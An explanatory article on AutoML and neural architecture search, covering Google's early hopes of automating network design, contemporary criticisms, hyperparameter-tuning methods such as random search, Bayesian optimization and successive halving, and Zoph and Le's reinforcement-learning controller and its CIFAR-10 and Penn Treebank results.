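# AutoML and neural architecture search as an early attempt to automate machine learning research

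## What was to be automated, and what was promised

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, means using software to make choices that a machine learning engineer would otherwise make by hand, such as what kind of model to use, how big it should be and how to train it. Neural architecture search, or NAS, is the part of AutoML that designs neural networks. Google and many other companies and universities worked on NAS between 2016 and about 2020. Google's work was an early attempt by a leading AI laboratory to automate part of its own research. Some of the people leading NAS research expected it to take over much of what machine learning experts do.

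The term "AutoML" has a broad and a narrow sense. According to *Whither AutoML?* (2021), a paper on automation in everyday machine learning work, the field began with automatic search for training settings and later expanded to other tasks, such as cleaning data and deploying finished models. In 2017 Google gave the name to its neural architecture search project, and much of the press coverage at the time used it in that narrower sense.

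### Training, and the choices that come before it

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result on. Training means finding good weights. A training program gives the network an example, such as a photograph labeled "frog", measures how far the network's output is from the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

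Before a neural network can be trained, someone has to choose its architecture and its hyperparameters. The architecture is the number of layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. In Synced's *A Conversation With Quoc Le* (2018), Le, who started Google's work on neural architecture search (NAS), described the decisions for an image network. Many of its layers are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and the designer must choose whether the filter covers 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 pixels. The designer also has to place the pooling layers, which shrink the image, and the skip connections, which carry a signal past several layers at once. Hyperparameters are settings that a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Training never settles if the learning rate is too high, and takes far too long if it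 is too low.

Experts have no theory for choosing the best combination, so they copy what worked on similar problems, change something, train the network and look at the score. "We do it by intuition," Le said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

The score has to come from examples the network did not train on, because a big enough network can memorise the ones it has seen. Researchers therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare candidate designs. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to measure the winning design.

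Keeping the test set separate matters even more for an automatic search than for hand design, because the search compares so many candidates. Suppose ten thousand networks all have a true error of exactly 5 percent, and a search measures each of them on 5,000 validation images. Chance typically moves a measurement by about 0.3 percentage points, and if those chance errors are independent, the lowest of the ten thousand measurements will be a little under 4 percent. On fresh test images that network's error would be about 5 percent, so reporting the validation figure would claim a large improvement where there is none. Real networks tend to misclassify the same images, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

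Researchers usually tested these methods on two public datasets. One of them, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. Researchers report the error rate, the percentage of the 10,000 test pictures that a network labels wrongly. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90 percent, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point equals ten pictures.

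The other, Penn Treebank, contains about a million words of newspaper text, and the task is to predict each next word. Performance is measured by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the words that actually came next. If a network gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, so the network was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and guessing uniformly at random from the 10,000-word vocabulary that researchers normally use with this dataset gives a perplexity of 10,000.

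Both datasets are small, so networks train on them quickly, which matters a lot when the plan is to train thousands. Researchers had also worked on both for years, so matching the best hand-designed networks on either was a real achievement.

Any automatic search for a design has three parts. The search space is the set of designs the software may consider, the search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate, and the evaluation method is the way of judging a candidate, most simply by training it and scoring it on the validation set. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, put the number of candidates for a typical ten-layer network at about 10 billion, which is what ten options at each of ten layers would give. At one minute of training per candidate, trying them all on one machine would take about 19,000 years. A workable search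 must therefore leave most designs out of the space, choose well among the rest, or judge them with less computation, and in practice it has to do some of each.

### What Google's leaders hoped for

Le traced the project to a lunch in 2014 with Jeff Dean, the head of the research group Google Brain. Both men had noticed how much time their colleagues spent tuning architectures and hyperparameters. Le told Synced that by 2016 he had estimated that an expert might need to try a hundred networks, and that an algorithm, lacking the expert's intuition, might be ten to a hundred times slower. He thought Google's computers could handle that. He would have counted 80 percent of human performance as a success, but he and Barret Zoph, then a resident at Google Brain, reported networks that did about as well as the best hand-designed ones on both CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank.

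At the AI Frontiers conference in January 2017, Dean said that problems were usually solved with a mixture of expertise, data and computation, and then asked, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reported the remark. The question was ambiguous, and over the next two years Dean and his colleagues used the word AutoML for at least three different hopes, usually without saying which they meant.

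The narrowest promise was that software would replace the expert at a single step, the design of the network. Le started there because a process that needs so much trial and error looked to him like a job for machine learning. Dean shared this view. In Tokyo in November 2017, he told reporters that Google's system might generate 15,000 or 20,000 models, train each on the problem at hand, and use the results to steer the next batch. He compared this to the way a human expert looks for a good model and called it "essentially automated now", as Sharma (2017) reported in *If data is the new oil*. A year later, Le predicted that within a couple of years software rather than people would produce the best networks, at least in computer vision.

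When Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced AutoML at the company's developer conference on May 17, 2017, he talked mostly about people who were not experts. In his post from the conference, *Making AI work for everyone*, he wrote that designing neural networks took so much time and expertise that only a small community could do it. He hoped that in three to five years AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers design new networks for their particular needs, "an ability that a few PhDs have today." Le and Zoph expressed the same hope for non-experts that day but gave no dates or numbers.

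In a spring 2018 talk, Dean guessed that 10,000 organisations worldwide were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data that they should be using for it (Dean, 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). His figures were rough, but few people disputed that there was a shortage of machine learning skills. *Building A.I. that can build A.I* (Metz, 2017) cited estimates that only 10,000 people worldwide could build such systems.

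Dean's proposed remedy was to replace the expert with computation. He made the boldest version of this proposal at Google's TensorFlow Developer Summit on March 30, 2018 (Gupta, 2018, *Highlights from TensorFlow Dev Summit 2018*), where he said that a hundred times as much computation could perhaps one day replace machine learning expertise. His only example was NAS.

Vanian (2018) reported the launch of Cloud AutoML in Fortune on January 17, 2018, and described it as part of Google's competition with Amazon and Microsoft for cloud customers. The first release, AutoML Vision, let a business upload its own pictures through a drag-and-drop interface and get back a model that could classify them. The launch announcement, *Cloud AutoML*, promised a simple pilot model in minutes and a full one in as little as a day. Disney was using the service to tag merchandise with characters and colours, and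 the Zoological Society of London planned to use it to identify the animals in millions of camera-trap pictures. Google also claimed better accuracy than generic image-recognition services on public datasets, but the announcement gave no figures and omitted the more informative comparison with what a competent engineer could have built from free software.

Proponents also hoped that automation would speed up research itself. Pichai wrote in an e-mail to MIT Technology Review that AutoML "could accelerate the whole field", and Le thought that what the search found might even help with the hard problem of getting software to learn without explicit direction from people. Otkrist Gupta, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had built a similar system after many frustrating hours of designing networks by hand. He expected the gain to come from the time saved, and told the magazine that automation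 would leave people "free to explore higher-level ideas".

Fulfilling one of these hopes is little evidence that the others will be fulfilled. A company can build a good tool for beginners without searching for new architectures. Software can design record-breaking networks through searches that only the richest laboratories can afford. Even then, research as a whole may go no faster if network design was not the bottleneck. Pichai's post moves within three sentences from neural nets that design neural nets to hundreds of thousands of developers, as if the first would lead to the second.

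### Doubts at the time

The earliest public objection was about money. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who had explored the idea of learning to learn in the 1990s, called the new results exciting but told MIT Technology Review that the method needed too much computing power to make replacing experts, even partly, practical yet. When a reporter asked Le and Zoph that May whether they were on track to put themselves out of a job, they laughed. Their experiments had used 800 graphics processors for weeks, and MIT Technology Review remarked that few companies could afford the power bill for such speculative research. The objection would hold only while the method remained expensive. It did not dispute that a cheaper version would do an expert's work, and Google already had a larger team trying to reduce the cost.

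Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches deep learning to programmers, raised objections in 2018 that cheap computation would not answer. She listed more than 30 tasks that machine learning practitioners do, including deciding which business problems to work on, combining data from sources with incompatible formats, dealing with missing values, choosing a model, finding out why it won't train, building it into a product, and watching for changes in the incoming data afterwards. Choosing an architecture is one task on that list, and in her judgement it is rarely the hardest or the slowest. She thought the hardest and slowest parts were cleaning data and dealing with how easily training fails.

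Her list came from experience rather than a survey, and it describes applied projects. A Google Brain researcher whose job is to invent image networks spends their time differently. Her argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that NAS would open machine learning to everyone, but a much weaker one to the idea that software could take over network design from the few people who do it for a living.

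Thomas also doubted that ordinary users needed new architectures. They could use transfer learning, which takes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains it a little further on a small new one. A network that has learned to recognize corners, wheels and dog faces from a million photographs needs relatively few extra pictures to learn flowers. In her view, transfer learning depends on one architecture working well for many similar problems, while running a separate search for every user depends on the opposite assumption, that each dataset has its own best architecture. She knew of no evidence for the latter. Google's own researchers had searched for an architecture on CIFAR-10 and then used it on ImageNet, a collection of about a million larger photographs. The two approaches were also hard to combine, because a new architecture has no trained weights to start from.

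Le discussed the same choice with Synced that November and offered a way around the practical clash. A user can search for an architecture on their own data, train the best one on ImageNet, and then adapt it to the task. This combines the methods, but it requires a full ImageNet training run, even for someone who may have only a thousand pictures of flowers. The two disagreed on the larger question. Le conceded that most people reused an existing network, and he called that the state of the art. But he predicted that searching directly on the user's data, without transfer, would give better networks within a few years. He said his group's research had already shown it to be better, but he pointed to no particular study.

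Thomas's last point was that Google had a motive for its claims, since it rents out computers and profits if people believe that computation is the key to machine learning. She added that this did not make the claims false. She also noted that a month before Dean asked for a hundred times more computation, he had co-written a paper on a search method that used about a thousand times less than the original. These positions don't contradict each other, because a laboratory can use the computation it saves to search more, but the more efficient method makes it harder to see why beginners should need a hundred times more.

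The organisers of the main AutoML workshop invited Thomas to give a keynote the following year. Her abstract, *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML* (Thomas, 2019), described the field's mission as making machine learning available to non-experts and speeding up research on it. Fast.ai had a very similar mission, she wrote, and had helped more than 200,000 non-experts without using any methods from the AutoML literature. The figure is fast.ai's own, and it doesn't show whether AutoML would have helped those people further. Still, it shows that work towards Pichai's goal did not have to wait for automatic network design.

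Google's researchers were franker about the limits of the approach than its slogans suggest. Le told Synced that his team still had to design the search space, because the space of all networks was too large to search, and that this brought human prior knowledge into the results. He called this "less than ideal" and wanted to reduce it. Dean said that the approach depended on having a good metric for the real goal. The product was also more sensible than the speeches, since Cloud AutoML Vision combined transfer learning with architecture search and so gave customers much of what Thomas recommended. Google presented it as a help to experts as well as beginners. Thomas herself thought that a few laboratories did a real service when they searched for good architectures and published them for everyone else to reuse.

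Le also argued that search would be useful even if experts were plentiful, because nobody has any intuition for how to meet some requirements, such as resisting images that an attacker has subtly altered to fool the network. The researcher adds the requirement to the score, and the software tries designs until one does well on both accuracy and robustness. Le told Synced that a colleague had done this in a small experiment on CIFAR-10 and found a network that withstood such attacks better than any before it. He also said that on mobile phones, where speed matters as much as accuracy, his team's search had beaten MobileNet v2, the industry's standard hand-made design, by two percent at the same speed.

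## Automatic tuning of hyperparameters

Researchers were automating the choice of hyperparameters long before Google began to search for architectures. Feurer and Hutter (2019), in the opening chapter of a book on AutoML, trace the work back to the 1990s. Tuning hyperparameters is simpler than searching for architectures because a hyperparameter is usually a number or a choice from a short list. An engineer can write down the whole search space in a few lines, for example a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1 and between one and four layers.

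Call the set of allowed settings Λ and one particular combination λ. Let V(λ) be the error on the validation set after training with λ. The task is to find

λ* = argmin V(λ), over all λ in Λ,

which means the combination with the lowest validation error. The difficulty is that nobody has a formula for V. To learn its value at one point, the software has to train a network with those settings, which can take minutes or weeks, and a second run from different random starting weights will give a slightly different answer. Training can calculate which way to nudge each weight, but a tuning program normally gets no such hint about the settings. It has to pick some combinations, run them and keep the best. Each run is called a trial, and tuning methods differ mainly in how they pick the trials and how long they let each one run.

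### Grids and random draws

The obvious method is grid search, in which the engineer lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. This works well with two settings, but seven settings with five values each require 78,125 trials.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) argued that choosing combinations of settings at random is better than testing every combination on a grid. Suppose an engineer is tuning two settings and only the learning rate makes any difference. A three-by-three grid uses nine trials to test three learning rates, repeating each with three values of the irrelevant setting, while nine random trials test nine different learning rates. Each additional irrelevant setting makes the grid more wasteful, and the engineer can't leave these settings out without knowing beforehand which they are.

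To see whether real problems look like this, they repeated experiments from a 2007 study they had both co-written. The original team had tuned small neural networks on eight image datasets, using grids that averaged about 100 trials. Random search over the same seven settings did as well or better with 8 trials. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate how strongly the error depended on each setting, and found that between one and four of the seven mattered on each dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied. The number of units in the network was important on one dataset and the penalty on large weights on another, so no single small grid would have suited all the datasets.

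A short calculation explains why so few trials can be enough. If a random draw has a 5 percent chance of landing in the best 5 percent of the search space, it has a 95 percent chance of missing. Sixty independent draws all miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so the chance that at least one hits is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Random search can still struggle in a large search space, even though this formula doesn't depend on the number of settings, because the best 5 percent of combinations may be mostly mediocre. If the good ones fill only a thousandth of the space, sixty draws find one about 6 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 3,000 draws. Adding settings that need precise values or allowing needlessly wide ranges makes the good combinations a smaller share of the space. When Bergstra and Bengio added more ways of preparing the data to their search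 space, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the old grids consistently, although with 64 or more it found better networks than before.

They also tried random search on deep belief networks, an older kind of deep network, with 32 settings. The 2007 team had tuned these networks with a combination of grid search and careful adjustment by hand. Random search matched that team's results on four of seven datasets, beat them on one and did worse on two. Bergstra and three colleagues had already called random search unreliable for these networks in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), where methods that learned from earlier trials did significantly better.

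### Learning from earlier trials

The usual way to learn from earlier trials is Bayesian optimization. After each trial, the software fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For any untried combination of hyperparameters, the model gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large where there have been few trials. The software then chooses whether to try a combination close to the best so far or one with a large σ.

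Most systems decide by expected improvement. If c is the lowest error found so far, a new trial that comes in below c improves on it by the difference, and one that comes in above c improves on it by nothing. When the prediction follows a normal distribution, the average improvement works out as

EI = σ · [u · Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c − μ) / σ.

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u. If the best error so far is 5.0 percent, a candidate with a predicted error of 4.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11 percentage points. A second candidate, with a predicted error of 5.2 percent and a standard deviation of 0.6, has an expected improvement of 0.15. The software tries the second one, even though it will probably turn out worse than the best so far.

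*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) used this method to choose the learning algorithm as well as its settings. WEKA is a free collection of mostly classical machine learning algorithms, such as decision trees and logistic regression. The paper treated the choice of algorithm as the top hyperparameter in a tree. If the software picks a decision tree, for example, only the settings for decision trees become active. The search covered 39 algorithms and 786 hyperparameters. The paper's stated aim was to help non-experts. Five years later, Pichai announced the same hope for Google's AutoML.

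Auto-WEKA was tested on 21 datasets against a random search over a grid of WEKA's methods and settings. It had 120 processor-hours for each dataset and the random search about 400, yet Auto-WEKA found a lower validation error on 20 of the 21. On the test data it did better on only 15, with three ties and three losses. Part of the difference arises because any large search tends to select settings that did well on the validation data partly by chance. On a set of 700 German credit records, the better of Auto-WEKA's two versions had a validation error of 19.6 percent against the random search's 22.4, but a test error of 28.3 percent against 27.3. Auto-WEKA did best on the largest datasets, where chance has less effect.

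On CIFAR-10, also among the 21 datasets, Auto-WEKA's best test error was 62 percent, two points better than random search but very poor even by the image recognition standards of the time. WEKA contained no convolutional networks, so tuning could not have produced one.

Whether Bayesian optimization is worth using depends on the problem. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the tuning service that Google built for its own staff, and compares several methods with a random search allowed twice as many trials. On artificial test functions, this random search was competitive only when there were more than about 16 settings to tune.

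*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a stronger test, a public contest held in 2020. Each team submitted a program, which got 16 rounds of eight guesses on each of 60 tuning problems. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search. The organisers had set up the contest to prove that Bayesian optimization was better, and one of them worked for a company that sells tuning as a service, but they scored entries on problems that the teams had never seen. The contest was limited to models small enough for each whole search to finish within half an hour on ordinary processors.

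### Stopping bad trials early

A trial with a very poor learning rate is often recognizable within a few minutes, and an engineer watching it would stop it. Successive halving automates this decision. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a version in which the software briefly trains models with many hyperparameter combinations, keeps the best fraction (not necessarily half, despite the name), trains those for longer, and repeats.

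Suppose the software keeps a third each time and starts with 27 combinations:

| Stage | Combinations still running | Passes through the training data, each | New passes in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 18 |

If each surviving configuration resumes training where it stopped, the search takes 81 passes, the same as three full training runs. Training all 27 configurations to the end would take 729 passes.

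The saving depends on early results predicting later ones, which they sometimes don't. A low learning rate can give poor results after one pass and the best results after 27. Hyperband, a method from 2017, reduces this risk by running several such contests. Some start many combinations on very short runs, and others start a few on longer runs, so a combination that improves slowly has a chance in at least some of them.

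Successive halving also leaves machines idle when many work in parallel, because each stage has to wait for its slowest trial before the next can begin. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced ASHA, a version that removes this wait. As soon as a trial ranks in the top third of those that have finished its stage so far, a free machine moves it to the next stage. ASHA therefore sometimes promotes a trial that later results would have ruled out. For example, if the first three trials to finish are all bad, it still promotes the best of them. Even so, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, ASHA often does much better in practice than the versions that wait. It later served as a baseline for architecture search too.

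Vizier used a still simpler rule, which stopped a trial if its best result so far was worse than the median of the earlier trials' running averages at the same point. Golovin and colleagues tested the rule on models including an image network for CIFAR-10 and a language model for Penn Treebank. The rule made random search two to three times faster, and the search still found the best trial every time.

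### What tuning showed about published progress

In 2017 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, of DeepMind and Oxford, used Vizier to check whether recent progress in language modelling was real. Their paper, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The three were the LSTM, a standard design from 1997; the recurrent highway network, a recent design by human experts; and the network that Zoph and Le's search had found at Google. Papers on the two newer designs had reported much lower perplexity on Penn Treebank than anyone had got from an LSTM.

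Melis and colleagues gave every design the same total number of weights, either 10 million or 24 million, and used Vizier to tune the same few hyperparameters for each. These were the learning rate, the share of weights used to represent words, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and several dropout rates. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives test perplexities for networks of about 24 million weights, except the earlier LSTM, which had 28 million.

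| Design | Best earlier figure, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Google's searched design | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM came last by a wide margin before the tuning and first on both sets of text afterwards. To check for luck, the researchers retrained their best models from different random starting weights, and concluded that a gap of 1.0 between two models was reliable. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 over Google's design on Penn Treebank is therefore probably real but small, and they described the designs as closely matched overall. The three designs were nearly level on a third dataset, where the models predict one character at a time.

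The most likely explanation is that researchers tune their own designs carefully but tune the older method they are comparing against much less, or copy its score from an earlier paper. Melis and colleagues thought the highway network probably gained so little from their tuning because its inventors had already tuned it carefully. They couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, and they tested Google's design with only one layer on the two word-level datasets. But *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) independently reported a score of 57.3 on Penn Treebank, using a plain LSTM and different training methods. It is hard to see how both groups could have got such results from LSTMs if the newer designs were as superior as the papers introducing them implied.

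Google's architecture search tried thousands of designs on Penn Treebank and found a good network, but a twenty-year-old design did slightly better on the same dataset once it was properly tuned. The gap grew to nearly four points on Wikitext-2, which the search had never used. Melis and colleagues suggested that the searched design might have been fitted too closely to Penn Treebank, but said they would need results for deeper versions to be sure.

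Feurer and Hutter list fairer comparisons among the main benefits of automatic tuning, and this episode supports their claim. It also shows that fair comparisons can require a lot of computation. Melis and colleagues wrote that the tuner needed thousands of trials before it stopped finding improvements, and that equally thorough tuning would take far more computation in machine translation, where the datasets are much larger.

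### Who used it

Inside Google, automatic tuning became routine. Golovin and colleagues called Vizier the company's de facto tuning engine and reported that one research project on recurrent networks had used it for millions of trials. Google also used Vizier to choose fonts and thumbnail sizes for web pages, and its developers used it to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with staff in Google's cafes as tasters. Song, Perel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Open Source Vizier* that it had by then tuned critical systems for thousands of users.

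Most researchers elsewhere kept tuning hyperparameters much as before. For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at two of the field's leading conferences how they had tuned their models. About 36 percent of the NeurIPS authors and 49 percent of the ICLR authors replied. According to Turner and colleagues, researchers had tuned hyperparameters for 80 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 88 percent of the ICLR papers, but had used anything more advanced than hand tuning, grid search or random search for only 7 and 6 percent. Varoquaux adds that almost half of those who tuned did it by hand and most of the rest used grid search, eight years after Bergstra and Bengio had explained its flaws.

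The typical paper tuned three to five settings with fewer than 50 training runs. That is defensible, since by the calculation above, 50 random draws have a 92 percent chance of hitting the best 5 percent of the space. But it is far fewer than 1,500 trials, and Varoquaux warned that tuning on this scale biases results. Most authors said they had tuned their baselines too, but the published summary doesn't show whether the baselines got as much tuning as the new method.

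Mila, a research institute in Montreal, asked its researchers why they avoided automatic tuning. *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* reports that they found the tools too complicated, thought they could do better by hand, and lacked the computing power. The contest results are evidence against the second reason, at least for small models. But Mila conceded that hand tuning has an advantage when a researcher can run only a few trials, because people remember what worked on similar problems and the software usually starts without that knowledge.

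### When a full trial costs too much

When a single training run takes weeks on thousands of processors, even ten trials are infeasible, so researchers have to choose hyperparameters in a way that takes less compute.

Vizier could reuse results from earlier tuning jobs. It fitted a statistical model to the oldest job, then a second model to whatever the first got wrong about the next job, and so on up to the current one. Golovin and colleagues tested this on artificial functions with ten settings, in a series of 30 jobs of only six trials each. By the end of the series, Vizier's best result was on average 37 percent as far from the true optimum as random search's. They intended the method for products with models that are expensive to train but that a company retunes year after year.

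Reusing settings without correction is riskier. Melis and colleagues took the best settings for a one-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank and applied them to Wikitext-2, which is also English text and only about twice as large. The perplexity was 76.3, compared with 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2 itself. That difference was bigger than any between the three designs on that dataset.

Developers of large language models usually have to tune hyperparameters on a small model, because tuning the big one directly would take too much computing power. The best learning rate generally falls as a network gets wider, so using the small model's rate can make the large run unstable. In the early 2020s, Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI developed a correction called maximal update parametrization, or muP. It sets the size of the starting weights and the learning rate of each layer according to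 the layer's width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one. The best base learning rate then stays roughly the same as width changes. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the rate for the inner layers is inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 is best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 is a sixteenth of that, or 0.00025.

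The alternative is to fit a scaling rule. Developers tune models at several small sizes, plot the best learning rate or batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) against model size and the amount of data, fit a curve, and read off the value for the large run. This requires less theory than muP but more trials, and the curve has to hold well beyond the last measured point. muP does not reliably carry over dropout and weight penalties, because the amount a network needs depends on the amount of data as well as the network's size. These made up most of the settings that Melis and colleagues tuned with Vizier.

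## How a search designs a network

Tuning software works through a list of settings whose length an engineer fixes in advance. An architecture is hard to put in that form because a network of 20 layers involves at least twice as many choices as a network of ten, and some of those choices concern which layers connect to which. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) instead represented an architecture as a string of symbols, since a recurrent network can learn to produce strings of varying length. They trained one recurrent network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks, which they called child networks.

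### Writing a design

The controller was an LSTM with two layers of 35 units each. For each layer of an image network, it chose the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), width (the same four options) and number (24, 36, 48 or 64). Each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, so a layer with more filters can pick out more patterns. For each choice, the controller gave each of the four options a probability, and the software used those probabilities to draw one at random. That option became the controller's next input, so the choice of filter width could depend on the height just chosen and on all the choices for earlier layers.

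The controller also chose the skip connections. For each layer i and each earlier layer j, it calculated

P(j feeds into i) = sigmoid(vᵀ tanh(W₁hⱼ + W₂hᵢ)).

Here hⱼ and hᵢ are the numbers in the controller's memory when it reached those two layers, and v, W₁ and W₂ are weights it learned. The sigmoid function converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1, which the software used to draw a yes or a no. Random draws can easily produce a network that won't run, so Zoph and Le added three repair rules. A layer with no input received the original picture. The end of the network combined any outputs that no other layer had used. If a layer's inputs had different sizes, the software padded the smaller ones with zeros.

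The software then built the child network and trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. It trained on 45,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and used the other 5,000 for validation. The child's reward was the cube of its best validation accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing makes differences between good networks count for more. Raising accuracy from 50 to 55 percent adds about 0.04 to the reward, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds about 0.13.

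### Learning from the results

Zoph and Le couldn't train the controller in the ordinary way, because a filter can be 3 or 5 pixels wide but nothing in between, and so the child's accuracy has no slope to follow. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Their rule, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It estimates the direction in which to change the controller's weights as

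∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b).

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the controller's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward of the designs it produces with those weights.
- m is the number of child networks in a batch. The sum over k runs through those networks, and the sum over t runs through the choices in each design.
- aₜ is the choice at step t, and P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability that the controller gave it, given the choices before it.
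- ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest.
- Rₖ is the reward of child network k.
- b is the baseline, a moving average of the scores of earlier networks in which recent ones count most.

The rule makes every choice in a child network's design more likely if the network's reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below. Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter widths a probability of 25 percent, the software draws 5 pixels, and the finished network receives a reward of 0.857 against a baseline of 0.80. The controller calculates its probabilities from four internal scores, one per width. The rule raises the score for 5 pixels in proportion to 0.75 × 0.057, or 0.043, and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.25 × 0.057, or 0.014. A reward of 0.743 would reverse the direction of these changes.

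This way of learning is crude because a single reward scores dozens of choices at once. A poor filter size in an otherwise excellent network becomes more likely along with the network's other choices. These mistakes average out only over many networks, since a filter size that lowers accuracy turns up more often in networks that fall short of the baseline. The baseline helps because all the rewards are positive. Without it, the rule would make every sampled choice more likely, though by different amounts. Subtracting b makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

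Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller with eight child networks each, so 800 networks trained at once. The search started with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 samples. It trained 12,800 networks in all, and the last ones had 20 layers.

That number is tiny compared with the search space. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, give the size of the space as

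C^N × 2^(N(N−1)/2),

where N is the number of layers and C is the number of combinations for each layer. Four heights, four widths and four filter numbers make 64 combinations, and over 15 layers that gives 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷ designs. Fifteen layers also have 105 possible skip connections, each of them present or absent, which multiplies the total by about 4 × 10³¹. The result is roughly 5 × 10⁵⁸.

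The search's 12,800 trials were very unlikely to find the best of the 4 × 10³¹ ways of arranging skip connections, but they only had to find a good one, and good ones were probably common. Zoph and Le took their best 15-layer network, which had a test error of 5.50 percent, and added every possible skip connection. The error rose to 5.56 percent, or six more misclassified pictures. When they removed all the skip connections, it rose to 7.97 percent. Skip connections clearly mattered, but a great many arrangements may have worked almost equally well.

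### What the first searches found

Zoph and Le searched three spaces for CIFAR-10 networks. In the simplest, the controller chose only filters and skip connections. In another, it also chose the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. For the deepest networks, they fixed pooling layers at layers 13 and 24 and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers instead of 39 separate layers. They also cut the options for the number of filters to 6, 12, 24 or 36. The table compares the results with two versions of DenseNet, a human design in which layers take input from many earlier layers.

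| Network | Layers | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over filters and skip connections | 15 | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Search that also chose strides | 20 | 2.5 million | 6.01% |
| Search with pooling and three-layer blocks | 39 | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| The same network with 40 more filters in each layer | 39 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | 100 | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC | 190 | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

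The search produced a network with an error of 4.47 percent. Zoph and Le lowered this to the 3.65 percent reported in the paper's abstract by widening every layer themselves, which multiplied the number of weights by five. The widened network beat the older DenseNet by 0.09 points, or nine pictures, which is too few to separate two networks with any confidence. It lost to DenseNet-BC by 0.19 points. Zoph and Le argued that DenseNet-BC wasn't an exact comparison, because it uses 1×1 convolutions to save weights and their own network did not. That is a reasonable defence of the search method, though the most accurate network in the table was still designed by humans. Their claim that the searched network "rivals" the best human design seems about right.

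The scores also depend partly on ordinary tuning. After the search ended, Zoph and Le took the design with the best validation accuracy and ran a small grid search over the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, a constant in one of the normalization steps, and the epoch at which the learning rate falls. They then fully trained the best version before testing it.

For Penn Treebank the controller designed something smaller, the formula with which a recurrent network updates its memory hₜ₋₁ after each new word xₜ. The simplest such formula is

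hₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁),

where the tanh function squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. An LSTM uses a more elaborate formula with a second memory, and the controller had to write a rival to it. It filled in a tree that started with eight combinations of xₜ and hₜ₋₁ and merged them until one output remained. At each point in the tree it chose whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four functions to apply to the result. It also chose where to attach the second memory. Zoph and Le counted about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible formulas, of which they let the search try 15,000. Each one trained for 35 epochs, and its reward was a constant divided by the square of its validation perplexity.

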